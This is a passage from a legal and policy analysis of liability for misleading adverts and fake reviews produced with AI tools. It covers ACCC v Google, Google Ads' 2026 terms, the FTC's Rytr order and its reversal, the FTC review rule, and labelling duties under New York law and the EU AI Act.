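The fourth judge, Hayne, agreed with the result for a narrower reason. The ACCC had accused Google of *making* false statements, and users would not have thought that Google was making them. But Hayne thought that displaying somebody else's misleading advert could break the law even if the publisher had not endorsed it. The Act gave publishers a defence if they had received an advert in the ordinary course of business and had no reason to suspect a breach. Hayne argued that this defence would serve no purpose if publishers were liable only for adverts they had endorsed. The joint judgment answered that a publisher might endorse an advert without realising that it was misleading, and would then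 need the defence.

The ACCC never argued that Google had helped the advertisers to break the law, so the High Court did not decide that question. Australia replaced section 52 in January 2011, but its current consumer law contains equivalents of both that section and the publisher's defence.

### When the software writes the claim

Suppose a shop's website says its pillows are filled with bamboo fibre, and Google's software generates the headline "Pillows that cure neck pain" from that page. Nobody at the shop has made this claim or seen the headline. The more the software's text differs from the advertiser's own words, the harder it is to say that Google is only passing them on.

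| What the advertiser supplies | What the software does | Is Google passing on the advertiser's statement? |
|---|---|---|
| A rival's name as a keyword, to appear as the headline | Inserts the name | Yes, under the 2013 ruling |
| "Half price today" and a picture of a full-price coat, as separate items | Shows them together | Probably, though the software chose the combination that misleads |
| A web page about bamboo pillows | Writes "Soft bamboo-filled pillows" | Arguably, because most of the claim comes from the page |
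| The same web page | Writes "Pillows that cure neck pain" | Hardly, because the advertiser never made the claim |

The second row is open to doubt. In the High Court, the ACCC argued that Google was responsible for combining one company's name with another's web address, but the argument failed because the advertisers had asked for that combination. That reason may not apply to Performance Max, because a shop that uploads ten headlines and ten pictures has not asked for any particular pair.

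In the last row, the joint judgment's first reason no longer applies. The judges relied on the advertiser having decided every relevant part of the advert, and here the software supplied the false part. Their second reason still applies, because the advert carries the shop's name and customers will take the claim as the shop's. According to Google's *Updates to AI labeling requirements (July 2026)* (2026), Google now allows labels on AI-made pictures and videos in adverts and may add some itself, but a label would be unlikely to persuade anyone that Google was endorsing the pillows.

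A court would therefore have to decide which reason mattered more. Authorship seems to matter more, because courts need to ask whether a company endorsed a statement when somebody else made it, and nobody else made this one. Google could reply that it writes on the shop's behalf, as an advertising agency would. That argument supports holding the shop responsible, but it does less to excuse Google, since more than one company can be responsible for the same advert.

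Google would also have trouble using the publisher's defence, which covers an advert that the publisher "received" for publication, because Google's own software would have written the advert. Losing the defence would matter a great deal if Hayne was right that displaying a misleading advert can be enough for a breach.

Google's best argument may be that it can't know whether an advertiser's claims are true. The joint judgment noted that, unless somebody complained, Google could not easily tell whether a business named in a headline was the advertiser's rival or its partner. Similarly, Google can't tell whether the pillows contain bamboo. But its software can check whether the shop's website mentions neck pain, so it is fairer to hold Google responsible for a claim its software invented than for one it copied from the advertiser.

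### What courts and regulators have done since

Two US lawsuits raise a similar question, although both concern section 230, the law LeadClick also tried to rely on. Search Engine Land's *Why ad approval is not legal protection*, an article by the marketer Ameet Khabra, cites Forrest v. Meta as a sign that a platform may lose section 230 protection if its tools help to develop the unlawful part of an advert. In the earlier CYBERsitter v. Google, according to Khabra, a court refused to dismiss claims that Google had helped to develop unlawful content. Khabra says a platform whose AI writes a false claim is arguably the developer of that claim.

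These cases give an injured customer only limited help. Even if a platform loses its section 230 protection, the customer still has to show that the platform broke the law. And when a court refuses to dismiss a case, it decides only that the case can continue.

In the UK, the ASA has held advertisers responsible for adverts that Google's tools assembled, and has not instructed Google to do anything. It did not need to decide whether Google was an author, because the CAP Code makes the marketer responsible.

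Ankit Sahni, a lawyer quoted in exchange4media's *If AI runs the campaign, who owns the mistake?* (2026), expects the law to depend increasingly on who had control. He would ask who supplied the facts behind the claim, who set up the tool and who could have overruled it. On this view, the pillow shop would be in a much better position if it couldn't have seen the headline before it ran, and in a worse one if it had ignored a preview. Sahni also thinks a platform can't necessarily use its terms to escape a statutory duty.

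The Australian case supports the last point. Google's terms at the time already made advertisers responsible for all advert content, "whether generated by or for Customer". The joint judgment quoted this wording, but based its decision to clear Google on who had written the adverts and how users would understand them.

### Google's terms since 1 July 2026

Under Google's US terms of November 2021, Google could use automated tools to format adverts and might also offer "optional" features that helped to create them. Advertisers could opt in or out of these features, but if they used them, they were "solely responsible" for the results.

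The new terms, which took effect on 1 July 2026, authorise Google to use automated features to "format, select, or generate targets, ads, or destinations on Customer's behalf" (Zazoun, 2026, *Google Ads' new Terms of Service*). Google can therefore choose the searches or audiences an advert should reach (its targets), write the advert, and pick the web page it leads to (its destination), all on the advertiser's behalf.

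Google told advertisers that the new terms reinforce their "continued obligation to review, approve, or remove" all campaigns and advert content that its features generate automatically. Advertisers must also have the rights to whatever they put into these features. A restaurant that gives Google a food blogger's photograph, for example, needs the blogger's permission.

Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Terms of Service Updated For AI Changes After 8 Years* (2026) reports that the word "optional" has gone from Google's terms. The report relies on a comparison of the old and new terms by Gemini, Google's own AI model, so it needs some caution. Common Thread Collective's *Google Ads New Terms of Service* (2026), a marketing agency's guide, says that advertisers can still turn some features off, but the general authorisation stays in the contract.

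The duty to review is demanding. Advertisers used Google's AI to generate nearly 70 million pieces of advert content in the last quarter of 2025, roughly 760,000 a day, according to figures in PPC Land's *Google Ads tells advertisers how their inputs will be used* (2026). PPC Land also points out that much of what customers see runs without individual human approval. Zazoun, whose company sells software for monitoring adverts, suggests a weekly check. But Google refreshes some generated text at least every 48 hours, so the wording could change three times between checks.

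An advertiser that removes a false headline two days after it first ran has done what Google asks but has still broken the Code under the ASA's approach.

Prasun Kumar, chief marketing officer of the property site Magicbricks, accepts that brands are accountable but objects to "blind accountability". He told exchange4media that platforms should let advertisers set limits before a campaign starts, see what the AI generated and where it ran, and reverse harmful changes. These controls would make the duty to review much fairer, since advertisers can't review headlines they aren't shown.

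### Who promises to pay whom

An indemnity is a promise to cover somebody else's losses. In advertising, it usually protects the party that wrote the contract. An operator's contract with an affiliate may require the affiliate to cover any losses from its adverts, and may let the operator withhold commission after a breach. The eBay Partner Network's standard contract includes both terms.

Google's US terms of 2021 also required the advertiser to cover Google's losses and legal fees from any third party's claim related to the advertiser's adverts, with no upper limit. Google gave no indemnity in return. Its liability was limited to direct losses and, for any one event, to what the advertiser owed it for the previous 30 days. An advertiser that spent $2,000 a month could therefore recover at most $2,000 for losses caused by a generated headline.

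Australian advertisers had better terms between November 2023 and June 2026. Google could not make them cover losses that resulted directly from its own negligence or misconduct. The limit on Google's liability was also higher, at the greater of three months' spending or A$25,000. However, the contract excluded losses from third parties' claims, so the higher limit would have been little help to an advertiser sued by its customers.

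The notice of the 2026 changes does not mention the indemnity. According to Search Engine Roundtable's AI comparison, the 30-day limit now depends only on the account involved in the dispute, which would lower the limit for a company with several accounts. The new US terms also make each side pay its own lawyers in arbitration, according to Boies Schiller Flexner's *Google seeks to change the rules as advertisers file arbitration demands*. A small advertiser could therefore spend more on lawyers than it recovers, even if it wins.

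According to exchange4media, Meta's separate terms for generative AI also make advertisers responsible for the adverts its tools produce.

An AI tool provider that offers an indemnity may limit it to intellectual property claims. The indemnity would help an affiliate if the tool copied a rival casino's slogan and the rival sued, but not if the tool invented a bonus, because the complaint would then be that the advert was false.

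### What a fined operator might get back

Suppose an affiliate's AI tool writes "Lose your first £50 and we'll refund it", an offer the casino never made. The affiliate publishes it without checking, and 400 people open accounts and lose £50 each. The casino refunds them £20,000 in total. It also pays a £300,000 fine to the Gambling Commission and £30,000 to lawyers, so it loses £350,000.

The operator still owes the affiliate £15,000 in commission. Its contract includes an indemnity and lets it keep unpaid commission to cover losses from a breach. The affiliate has £10,000 in the bank and no insurance.

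| Source of money | What the operator can claim | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid commission | £15,000 | £15,000 |
| The affiliate's indemnity | The remaining £335,000, or £35,000 if a court won't enforce the indemnity for the fine | £10,000 |
| The AI tool provider | Nothing under a contract, because the affiliate was the customer | £0 |
| **Total recovered** | | **£25,000** |

The operator bears the other £325,000. The affiliate can't pay even the £50,000 it would owe without the fine, so it makes no difference here whether a court would enforce the indemnity for the fine. If the affiliate were a large company, the operator might recover £350,000 if the court enforced the indemnity for the fine, but only £50,000 if it didn't.

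The affiliate could try to recover its losses from the AI tool provider. If the affiliate pays £80 a month for the tool and the provider limits its liability in the same way as Google's 2021 terms, the affiliate could recover no more than £80. It would also have to show that the provider had broken a promise, which is difficult if the contract makes the user responsible for checking the output. The operator, which has no contract with the provider, could try suing it for negligence, but courts are generally reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses in such claims.

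If the operator had generated the advert itself with Google's tools, it would have a contract with Google. It would again need to find a promise that Google had broken. On the same 2021 terms, if it had spent £40,000 in the previous 30 days, it could recover at most £40,000 of its £350,000 loss. If one of the 400 customers also sued Google, the operator might have to pay Google's legal costs as well as its own.

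Unpaid commission is the most dependable of these sources because the operator already holds the money. An operator that pays affiliates three months in arrears will usually have more to keep after a breach than one that pays every week. Operators could also require affiliates to carry insurance, although a small affiliate might not be able to afford it, and the insurer might refuse to cover a regulator's fine.

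## An AI writing tool sanctioned and then cleared (Rytr, 2024 and 2025)

Rytr, a US company, only supplied text and left its customers to decide whether and where to publish it, whereas Google displays the adverts its software writes. In September 2024 the FTC accused Rytr of breaking the law by selling a tool that wrote customer reviews, and Rytr accepted an order barring it from selling such tools. In December 2025 the FTC cancelled the order because it no longer thought Rytr had done anything unlawful. Both decisions depended largely on means and instrumentalities, the doctrine that a company breaks the law itself if it gives others the means to deceive consumers.

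### How the tool wrote a review

Rytr sold a "writing assistant" with 43 functions, including emails, story plots and Google search adverts. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, customers paid $9 a month for 100,000 characters or $29 for unlimited text, and Rytr earned $3.8 million between June 2022 and May 2023. In April 2021 it had added a function called "Testimonial & Review", which worked like this:

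1. The user chose a language, a tone such as "convincing" or "critical", and a level of creativity.
2. The user typed a name and a title for the review.
3. The tool wrote up to three versions.
4. The user could copy one and post it on another website.

The tool generated reviews with details that its users had not typed. When one user entered "this product" and "dog shampoo", it generated a review in the voice of a delighted dog owner whose pet smelled better, shed less hair and had a shinier coat. When another user entered "this roofing company near me" and "called them for roof inspection", the review began "I am a roofer by trade" and described more than two years as a customer.

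Some subscribers generated far more reviews than anyone could write from experience. Rytr's records showed that 24 subscribers had each generated over 10,000. One generated more than 83,000 reviews of particular packing and moving services. In December 2022, another generated over 39,200 reviews for "replica" designer handbags and watches, or more than 1,260 a day. A third signed up with a business email address and generated thousands of reviews for a business of the same name. However, the FTC did not allege that anyone had published any of these reviews.

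### Two theories and a ban

The FTC's commissioners split three to two. The majority's first theory was that Rytr had given its subscribers the means to deceive. The majority argued that because the tool added details unrelated to what the user had typed, its reviews would "almost certainly be false" for anyone who posted them.

The second theory was that Rytr had engaged in an unfair practice. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The majority expected that shoppers would waste money because they couldn't tell fake reviews from real ones, and that honest competitors would lose sales. It saw almost no legitimate uses of the tool to weigh against these harms.

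Rytr settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order* of 16 December 2024 banned it from selling or promoting any service dedicated to, or advertised for, writing consumer reviews or testimonials. The order was to last 20 years and required no payment. Rytr could keep its other writing functions, which customers could presumably still have used to write reviews. The Consumer Federation of America and two other groups wanted the FTC to make Rytr block prompts that were clearly meant to produce reviews in bulk. The FTC (2024) replied that the ban was broad enough.

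Consumer Reports (2024), a consumer organisation, supported the case, arguing that fake reviews persist because those responsible, including platforms that tolerate or facilitate them, face too few consequences. Critics included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and two technology trade associations. They objected that the FTC was punishing a company merely for offering a service that others could misuse. The majority answered that a company would not break the law simply by offering to generate reviews. It said it objected to this tool because it could produce unlimited, detailed and genuine-sounding reviews from minimal input.

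Advertising lawyers also had doubts. Kelley Drye's *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position on Unfairness* treated the case as a departure from earlier practice. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Using AI for Product Reviews and Testimonials* argued that a writing assistant is no more an instrument of deception in itself than a good editor is.

### The two dissents

*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) traced the means and instrumentalities doctrine to a 1922 Supreme Court case. Winsted Hosiery had falsely labelled its clothing as wool. The shops that bought it knew the truth, so the company argued that it had deceived nobody. The court held the company responsible because its labels allowed the shops to deceive their customers.

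Ferguson thought Rytr's tool was different because people could use it to write honest reviews as well as false ones. If the mere possibility of misuse were enough, he argued, the makers of pencils, printers and Microsoft Word would be breaking the law too. He compared two copyright cases. The Supreme Court refused to hold Sony liable for customers who copied programmes illegally with its video recorders, because the recorders had substantial lawful uses. It ruled against Grokster, whose file-sharing software also had lawful uses, because the company intended to promote illegal copying.

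Ferguson concluded that the supplier of a product with both legitimate and deceptive uses is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use it to deceive. He pointed out that the LeadClick test also requires knowledge. He also thought the case threatened free speech, since the tool helped people write. But he accepted that he might have supported the case if the tool had no legitimate use.

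*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024) focused on unfairness. Holyoak argued that even an inaccurate draft can be useful. For example, a dog owner who reads in a draft that the shampoo reduced shedding might remember that her own dog now sheds more, and say so in her review. Holyoak also asked why Rytr would offer three versions to compare if it expected users to post them without reading them.

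Holyoak thought the ban went too far, because it removed a useful service instead of dealing with its misuse. Rytr had already stopped offering the feature, but she also worried about other companies. They follow FTC settlements and may change their behaviour to avoid a similar case, even if a court would have rejected the FTC's theory.

### Three ways to supply the means to deceive

By December 2025 Ferguson was the FTC's chairman and Holyoak had left. He and Mark Meador, the only other commissioner, voted to set the order aside, and Rytr consented. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* describes three situations in which the doctrine may apply.

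In the first, a company supplies deceptive marketing material that a seller passes on to consumers. For example, a manufacturer gives shops a misleading list price, and the shops repeat it to their customers. The commissioners wrote that the FTC had not accused Rytr of creating such material, only of selling a tool that its customers might have used to create it.

In the second, the product is inherently deceptive. Ferguson's dissent gives the example of mislabelled art that dealers sell to the public. The FTC also used the doctrine for decades against makers of punch boards, which shops used for illegal lotteries. The commissioners reasoned that Rytr's tool did not belong in this group because a real customer could use it to write a first draft and then correct it.

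In the third, the supplier knows, or has reason to know, that its customer will use the product to break the law. Waltham Watch, a clockmaker, had licensed its famous name to another company. It knew the licensee was using the name to make buyers think Waltham had made the clocks, and it did nothing. Rytr's records showed that some subscribers had generated thousands of reviews, but the FTC had not alleged that Rytr knew, or had reason to know, what those subscribers did with the reviews.

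The commissioners rejected the unfairness theory because they found no adequate allegation that the tool had injured consumers or was likely to, and no evidence that any harm would outweigh its benefits. They counted the time it saved as a benefit. They did not dispute the majority's point that shoppers would struggle to recognise a fake review.

### Is the tool like a pencil?

The comparison with pencils and printers is a good argument against making a company liable for every conceivable misuse of its product. But unlike a pencil, Rytr's tool made up details its user hadn't supplied, including the roofer and his two years as a customer. A user who typed only "dog shampoo" had given it no experience to describe, so it had to invent one to write a detailed review. The comparison with a good editor has the same weakness, since an editor would probably ask whether the customer really was a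 roofer.

This makes the commissioners' treatment of the first situation less convincing. The 2024 majority had accused Rytr of creating "false and deceptive written content". The commissioners' best reply is that an invented review deceives no one until someone presents it as real. A web designer might use one to fill space in a page layout. The lack of a published review was therefore a serious gap in the FTC's case. If the FTC had found the dog shampoo review on a shop's website, with the invented details still in it, Rytr would have looked much more like a supplier of deceptive material.

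The commissioners were also strict about what counted as knowledge. No one could have hired enough removal firms to write 83,000 honest reviews of them, and Rytr had the records. But the FTC did not allege that anyone at Rytr had looked at those records, or that Rytr had received complaints and carried on. Evidence of either could have supported a reasonable case under the third situation. The 2024 majority would have done better to look for published reviews and signs of knowledge before it settled, because its allegations left its theory easy to attack.

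The commissioners' reasoning on benefits was weaker. They counted the tool's ability to write genuine-sounding reviews quickly as a benefit to consumers. That ability helps a customer describing a real purchase, but it would also help somebody posting fake reviews. The commissioners criticised the majority for offering no evidence that the harm outweighed the benefits, but gave no evidence of how many people had used the tool honestly.

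### How far the decision reaches

The December 2025 decision has less authority than a court judgment. Two commissioners on a five-seat commission made it, and one of them had dissented in the original case. No court ruled on the ban or its removal, so later commissioners could take a different view.

The commissioners were also carrying out a political instruction. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes the Rytr decision as the FTC's first action under the plan. But Ferguson had made most of the legal argument in his dissent, before the plan existed.

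The FTC's decision to set aside the Rytr order was unusual. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* says that the FTC has reopened a decision on its own initiative only a handful of times in the past 25 years, nearly always to modify the order rather than cancel it. Orders against other AI companies may not be set aside often either. DLA Piper's *FTC issues consumer review warning letters and vacates AI consent order* (2025) points out that Rytr was the only AI-related case Ferguson had voted against at the FTC.

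The commissioners also did not give toolmakers general immunity. They based their decision on the facts alleged against Rytr and wrote that the doctrine covers "at least" three situations, which leaves room for others. The FTC also said it would continue to act against companies that use AI to break the law or that mislead consumers about what their AI can do. Ferguson had supported a case against DoNotPay for misleading consumers in this way the same day he dissented in Rytr.

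### The same test for other tools

The three situations give different results for different kinds of AI tool. The table applies where somebody has published a false advert, which the FTC never alleged in Rytr.

| | Did it supply deceptive material? | Is it inherently deceptive? | Did it know, or have reason to know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbot | Arguably, if it invented the false part | No | Only if it had evidence about that user |
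| Advertising platform's text generator | More likely, if it invented the claim and the advert ran unchanged | No | Perhaps after a complaint about that advertiser |
| Service sold for fake testimonials | Yes, if it wrote them | Yes | Yes, from its own sales pitch |

A general chatbot has so many honest uses that the second situation cannot apply to it. If an affiliate asked one for quotes from three happy casino customers and published them as real, the provider normally wouldn't know. But if the provider's staff investigated the account, found the fake quotes online and let the affiliate continue, its position would resemble Waltham Watch's.

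An advertising platform is closer to the deception because the advert can run without anybody copying or editing the text. If its generator invents a claim, such as that the pillows cure neck pain, the platform has both written the claim and shown it to consumers. The FTC could then try to show that the platform had deceived consumers directly, and might not need the means and instrumentalities doctrine, which it developed for suppliers that don't deal with consumers themselves. The platform would probably reply that the claim was the pillow shop's and rely on section 230.

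The easiest case to judge is a service that openly offers businesses five-star reviews from invented customers. It has no honest use, and its owner can hardly claim not to know what buyers want it for. Rytr's function had a neutral name, and real customers could use it to write their own reviews. A harder case would be a tool sold only to businesses for writing their customers' testimonials. It could turn notes from a real interview into a readable quote, but a business without such notes could use it only to make something up.

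### What the FTC's rule on fake reviews requires

Clearing Rytr did not make it lawful to publish false content its tool generated. An FTC rule specifically on reviews and testimonials has been in effect since 21 October 2024. Under the rule, a consumer review is a customer's opinion published on a website, or part of one, that collects such opinions. A testimonial is an advertising message that people are likely to take as the view of a customer or celebrity.

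The FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025) sets out the rule in full. A business must not write, create or sell a review or testimonial that materially misrepresents whether the reviewer exists, whether they used the product, or what their experience with it was. This part of the rule does not mention whether the business knew about the misrepresentation. Under a separate part, a business that buys reviews of its own products or spreads testimonials about them is liable only if it knew, or should have known, that the reviews or testimonials were false.

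Suppose an affiliate uses an AI tool to write a dog shampoo testimonial from "Emma", who does not exist, and puts it in an advert. The affiliate has created a fake testimonial, and it is no excuse that the tool made her up. The shampoo company is liable if it caused the advert to run and should have known that Emma was fake. If she claims to have used the shampoo for two years and it went on sale last month, the company would find it hard to argue that it couldn't have known.

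In published answers to common questions about the rule, FTC staff say businesses have no general duty to investigate every review but should act on warning signs. These include reviews that mention the wrong product, arrive in unusually large numbers, or appear too soon after purchase. A business should also not write a testimonial for somebody without a reasonable basis for thinking it accurately describes that person's experience. An AI draft would not meet this standard unless somebody checked it with the customer.

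This part of the rule covers false statements about experience, not opinion. According to the FTC staff, it wouldn't cover a customer who says she likes a shampoo when she doesn't. It would cover a false statement that her dog now sheds less hair, because that describes something that happened. Ordinary consumers are not liable for what they write, but advertising agencies and brokers of fake reviews can be.

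Businesses may still use AI-generated presenters, as long as the testimonial itself is not fake. The FTC explained in the Federal Register (2024), the US government's official journal, that it limited the ban to material misrepresentations partly to avoid outlawing virtual influencers (computer-generated characters used in marketing).

It is less clear whether a toolmaker can "create" or "sell" a fake review under the rule. A text counts as a consumer review only once it is on a website, so the rule would not cover a draft that nobody posted. If a subscriber did post it, the FTC could argue that the toolmaker had created it. The toolmaker would reply that, unlike a broker, it had sold a writing service rather than fake reviews.

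As with the FTC's other trade rules, only knowing violations can lead to civil penalties. For 100 invented reviews, the maximum would be about $5.3 million if each counted separately. The court decides how to count them and can set a much lower figure. DLA Piper found only one case in which the FTC had alleged a breach of the rule by late December 2025. It was against Growth Cave, a company accused mainly of false earnings claims. On the day it cleared Rytr, the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies about possible breaches.

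### Contributing to unlawful marketing in Sweden

According to CMS, section 23 of Sweden's Marketing Practices Act also allows liability for those who contribute to unlawful marketing, such as a creative agency. The advertiser remains fully responsible. An agency that used an AI tool to invent Emma for a Swedish shampoo company could therefore be liable alongside its client.

The AI tool provider is harder to classify because it would have contributed words to the advert without working on the campaign or knowing that it existed. A provider that designed a testimonial template for the shampoo company would be closer to an agency than one that sold general access to a chatbot.

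On 1 April 2026, Sweden's Patent and Market Court widened what counts as marketing. A mobile phone operator's AI chatbot had wrongly told a customer that the company offered no telephone support, and the court held that this answer was misleading marketing even though the chatbot was not trying to sell anything. Moffatt had to prove reliance and a loss to recover money from Air Canada, but the Swedish case was about whether the company had marketed itself unfairly. If contributor liability applies to chatbot answers as it does to adverts, a firm that builds a customer service chatbot for one client may have more reason to worry than the maker of a general writing tool.

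### Action against AI companies in 2026

The FTC's best-known moves against AI companies in 2026 have been about consumer safety rather than adverts by the companies' customers. On 30 September it confirmed it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others over possible dangers to consumers, according to SecurityWeek's *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (2026). In October it demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic, as CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports.

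The FTC had also proposed a policy statement on AI accuracy that summer. It warned that companies that "alter or steer" their models' outputs to comply with laws in Colorado and other states may be deceiving consumers, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. Techdirt's *The FTC Would Like To Decide Which AI Answers Are Too Woke* (2026) criticises this as an attempt to police the content of AI answers in the name of consumer protection. The proposal could make a toolmaker responsible for misleading people through its own model, which is different from being responsible for a fake review that a subscriber posts.

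State regulators might be more willing than the FTC to bring a case like Rytr. Hogan Lovells expects they may use their own consumer laws where the FTC has changed its priorities. The FTC's decision to clear Rytr would not bind them, and a state that could present published reviews as evidence would avoid the main weakness of the 2024 case.

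## Labelling laws that divide duties between toolmaker and advertiser (New York and the European Union, 2026)

The FTC sanctioned Rytr for what its tool could write, but later decided it had no grounds for doing so. The EU's AI Act avoids that argument by requiring the toolmaker's system to mark everything it generates as AI-made, regardless of what customers do with the output. Whoever uses the tool has a separate duty to tell the audience about deepfakes. New York's law on AI-generated performers in adverts requires nothing of the toolmaker.

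### New York's law on synthetic performers

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) defines a synthetic performer as a digital figure made or altered with generative AI or other software and meant to pass for "a human performer who is not recognizable as any identifiable natural performer". The law therefore covers invented people, like the young man in the Midnite advert, but not a copy of a famous footballer.

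Anyone in the business of dealing in a product or service who "produces or creates" an advert for it must conspicuously disclose any synthetic performer in the advert. The duty applies only if that business has actual knowledge that the performer is synthetic. A clothes shop that buys a video from a freelancer and honestly believes the model is real does not break the law, even if it should have asked.

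The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each one after that. The law has no rule for counting violations. If each of 20 unlabelled videos counted as a separate violation, the shop would owe $96,000.

The law does not apply to

- adverts for films, television programmes, video games and similar works, if the advert uses the performer in the same way as the work does;
- audio adverts;
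- adverts that use AI only to translate a human performer's words;
- the newspapers, broadcasters, streaming services, billboards and other media that carry an advert.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's synthetic performer disclosure law on 11 December 2025, and it took effect on 9 June 2026, according to Cooley's *New York Enacts ‘Synthetic Performer’ Disclosure Law for Advertisements* (2026). The law applies to any advert distributed in the state, according to Neumann's *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law* (2026), so a British company advertising to New Yorkers has to comply. It leaves section 230 unchanged.

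Under New York's law, the presence of a synthetic performer triggers the duty to disclose, whether or not the advert is misleading, according to Croke Fairchild's *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026). This makes more sense for a law that is partly about jobs. Its biggest supporter was the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, according to Huamani's *Ads in New York must now label AI-generated 'synthetic performers'* (2026). The American Association of Advertising Agencies opposed it, arguing that it would create uncertainty and burden brands and their agencies.

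It is unclear whom the law covers when an affiliate makes a casino's advert. Read literally, it covers only a business that both produces the advert and deals in what is advertised. The casino did not produce the advert, and the affiliate deals in marketing rather than gambling. An older part of the same section, about dealers who advertise without saying that they are dealers, extends to agents and to anyone who "causes, directly or indirectly" an advert to appear, but the new part has no such wording. A court might decide that promoting a casino for commission counts as dealing in its services, which would bring in the affiliate. The casino would still have a defence if it had never seen the advert, because it would lack actual knowledge.

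### Marking and disclosure under the AI Act

Article 50 of the AI Act separates the toolmaker's duty from the advertiser's. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets these duties, although only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

A *provider* develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. The provider must ensure that the system's output carries a machine-readable mark and that software can detect the output as AI-generated. Tools that only help with standard editing are exempt.

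The *deployer*, the professional user with authority over the AI system, must disclose a deepfake in a way that people can see or hear without special software. For example, if an affiliate generates a video of a woman praising a casino app, the affiliate must add a visible label even though the toolmaker has already put a hidden mark in the file. If the affiliate forgets, the toolmaker has still met its own duty.

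The Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered image, audio or video that resembles "existing" people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The Commission interprets "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist, such as an invented woman, but not a dragon. That is broader than the word's usual meaning, and an advertiser could challenge it in court. But a narrower reading would exclude most of the AI-generated models and customers in adverts.

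| What AI contributed to the advert | New York | EU, on the Commission's reading |
|---|---|---|
| A realistic invented presenter in a video | Label | Label |
| A recognisable footballer's likeness | No label | Label |
| A picture of a burger that looks better than the real one | No label | Label |
| A mountain behind a real car | No label | No label, unless it misleads people about the car |
| A cloned voice in a radio advert | No label | Label |
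| The words "Soft bamboo-filled pillows" | No label | No label |
| The words "Pillows that cure neck pain" | No label | Possibly, unless a person has checked them |

The last row depends on a separate rule about text that informs the public on matters of public interest. The Commission excludes ordinary advertising copy from this rule, but not copy that makes claims about health, consumer safety or sustainability. Very short text that conveys no real information is also excluded. Text covered by the rule needs no label if someone with relevant knowledge has checked the facts and a person or company takes editorial responsibility. A company could not use this exception for a health claim written by Google's software if nobody had read it.

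Deepfakes in evidently creative or satirical works need only a lighter form of disclosure, which could apply to an obviously comic advert. But the Commission lists a synthetic influencer simply testing a sponsored product as an example of content that needs the normal label.

### What applies in December 2026

Both duties now apply in full. Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026, a few days after an amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, came into force. According to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), the Omnibus postponed the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 but did not change the substance of the transparency duties. It gave deployers no extra time to comply with Article 50, and gave providers extra time only to add machine-readable marks, if their systems were already on the market before 2 August. That extension ended on 2 December (Jarovsky, *New AI Act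 Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

The Commission does not require labels on deepfakes generated before 2 August, so an affiliate could apparently reuse an unlabelled video from July. For text, the cutoff applies to the publication date instead.

The maximum fine is the higher of €15 million and 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or the lower of the two for small and medium-sized businesses. The maximum would therefore be €30 million for a gambling group with a turnover of €1 billion and €6,000 for an affiliate with a turnover of €200,000.

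### Who is the deployer when an affiliate generates the advert?

The affiliate, not the operator, is normally the deployer. The guidelines do not mention affiliates, but they say that a deployer is whoever takes responsibility for deciding to use an AI system and how to use it. In the casino example, the affiliate made both decisions.

In the Commission's closest example, a company that commissions an advert from an agency is not a deployer if it has no say in whether or how the agency uses AI. An operator is usually even less involved, because it did not order the particular advert.

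An operator can become a deployer if it helps decide how affiliates use AI. A company is still the deployer when contractors run the system on its behalf and under its control. A casino that gave affiliates an avatar generator and chose the faces and scripts would probably be a deployer, perhaps alongside the affiliate.

It is less clear whether approving a finished video is enough. The Commission's description of authority includes the system's outputs, so a regulator could argue that it is. The better view is that an operator that only accepts or rejects a video has not decided to use AI. But if it sends the video back and asks for a new presenter, it has started to direct the tool.

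Operators can safely require labels in their affiliate contracts, because the guidelines say that labelling content does not in itself make a company a deployer. The labelling duty can apply to individual affiliates, because anyone who regularly earns money from an activity is acting professionally. It also covers deployers outside the EU who foresee an audience in the EU. For example, a blogger in Manchester who aims AI-generated casino videos at Irish customers would be a deployer.

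This is almost the reverse of the approach taken by the ASA, which always holds the business whose product is on sale responsible. Under the AI Act, an operator can avoid the labelling duty by leaving the AI work to affiliates, who face much smaller fines. The Act would deter unlabelled adverts better if it also required businesses to take reasonable steps to make sure their paid promoters label deepfakes.

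### Google leaves the choice to the advertiser

Google introduced AI labels across its advertising products in July 2026. According to Google's *AI Transparency in ads*, advertisers can put a label in the image or video themselves or use a setting that asks Google to add one, and Google also labels some adverts generated by its own tools. Search Engine Journal's *Google Ads requires disclosure for AI generated content* reports that the labels appear where the law requires them, including in the EU, India and New York.

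Google makes the advertiser decide whether an advert needs a label, so an affiliate that runs its own Google account would have to decide for itself. Google also warns that using its labelling setting does not guarantee compliance with any particular regulation, so an advertiser that follows Google's process can still break the law.

PPC Land's *Google shifts AI ad labeling liability entirely to advertisers* concludes that the advertiser has all the legal responsibility for disclosure, and that Google and the website showing the advert have none. That is broadly right for the visible label, but as a provider, Google must still put a machine-readable mark on pictures its tools generate, regardless of its terms for advertisers.

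The advertiser can easily get the decision wrong, because the person who sets up the campaign may not know how somebody else made the video. Search Engine Journal notes that companies will need to keep records of their AI use. Even if the decision is correct, Loves Data's *What are AI labels in Google Ads?* explains that a label inside a picture may disappear when Google crops or resizes the advert for a different space. Google recommends turning off image enhancements that could do this.

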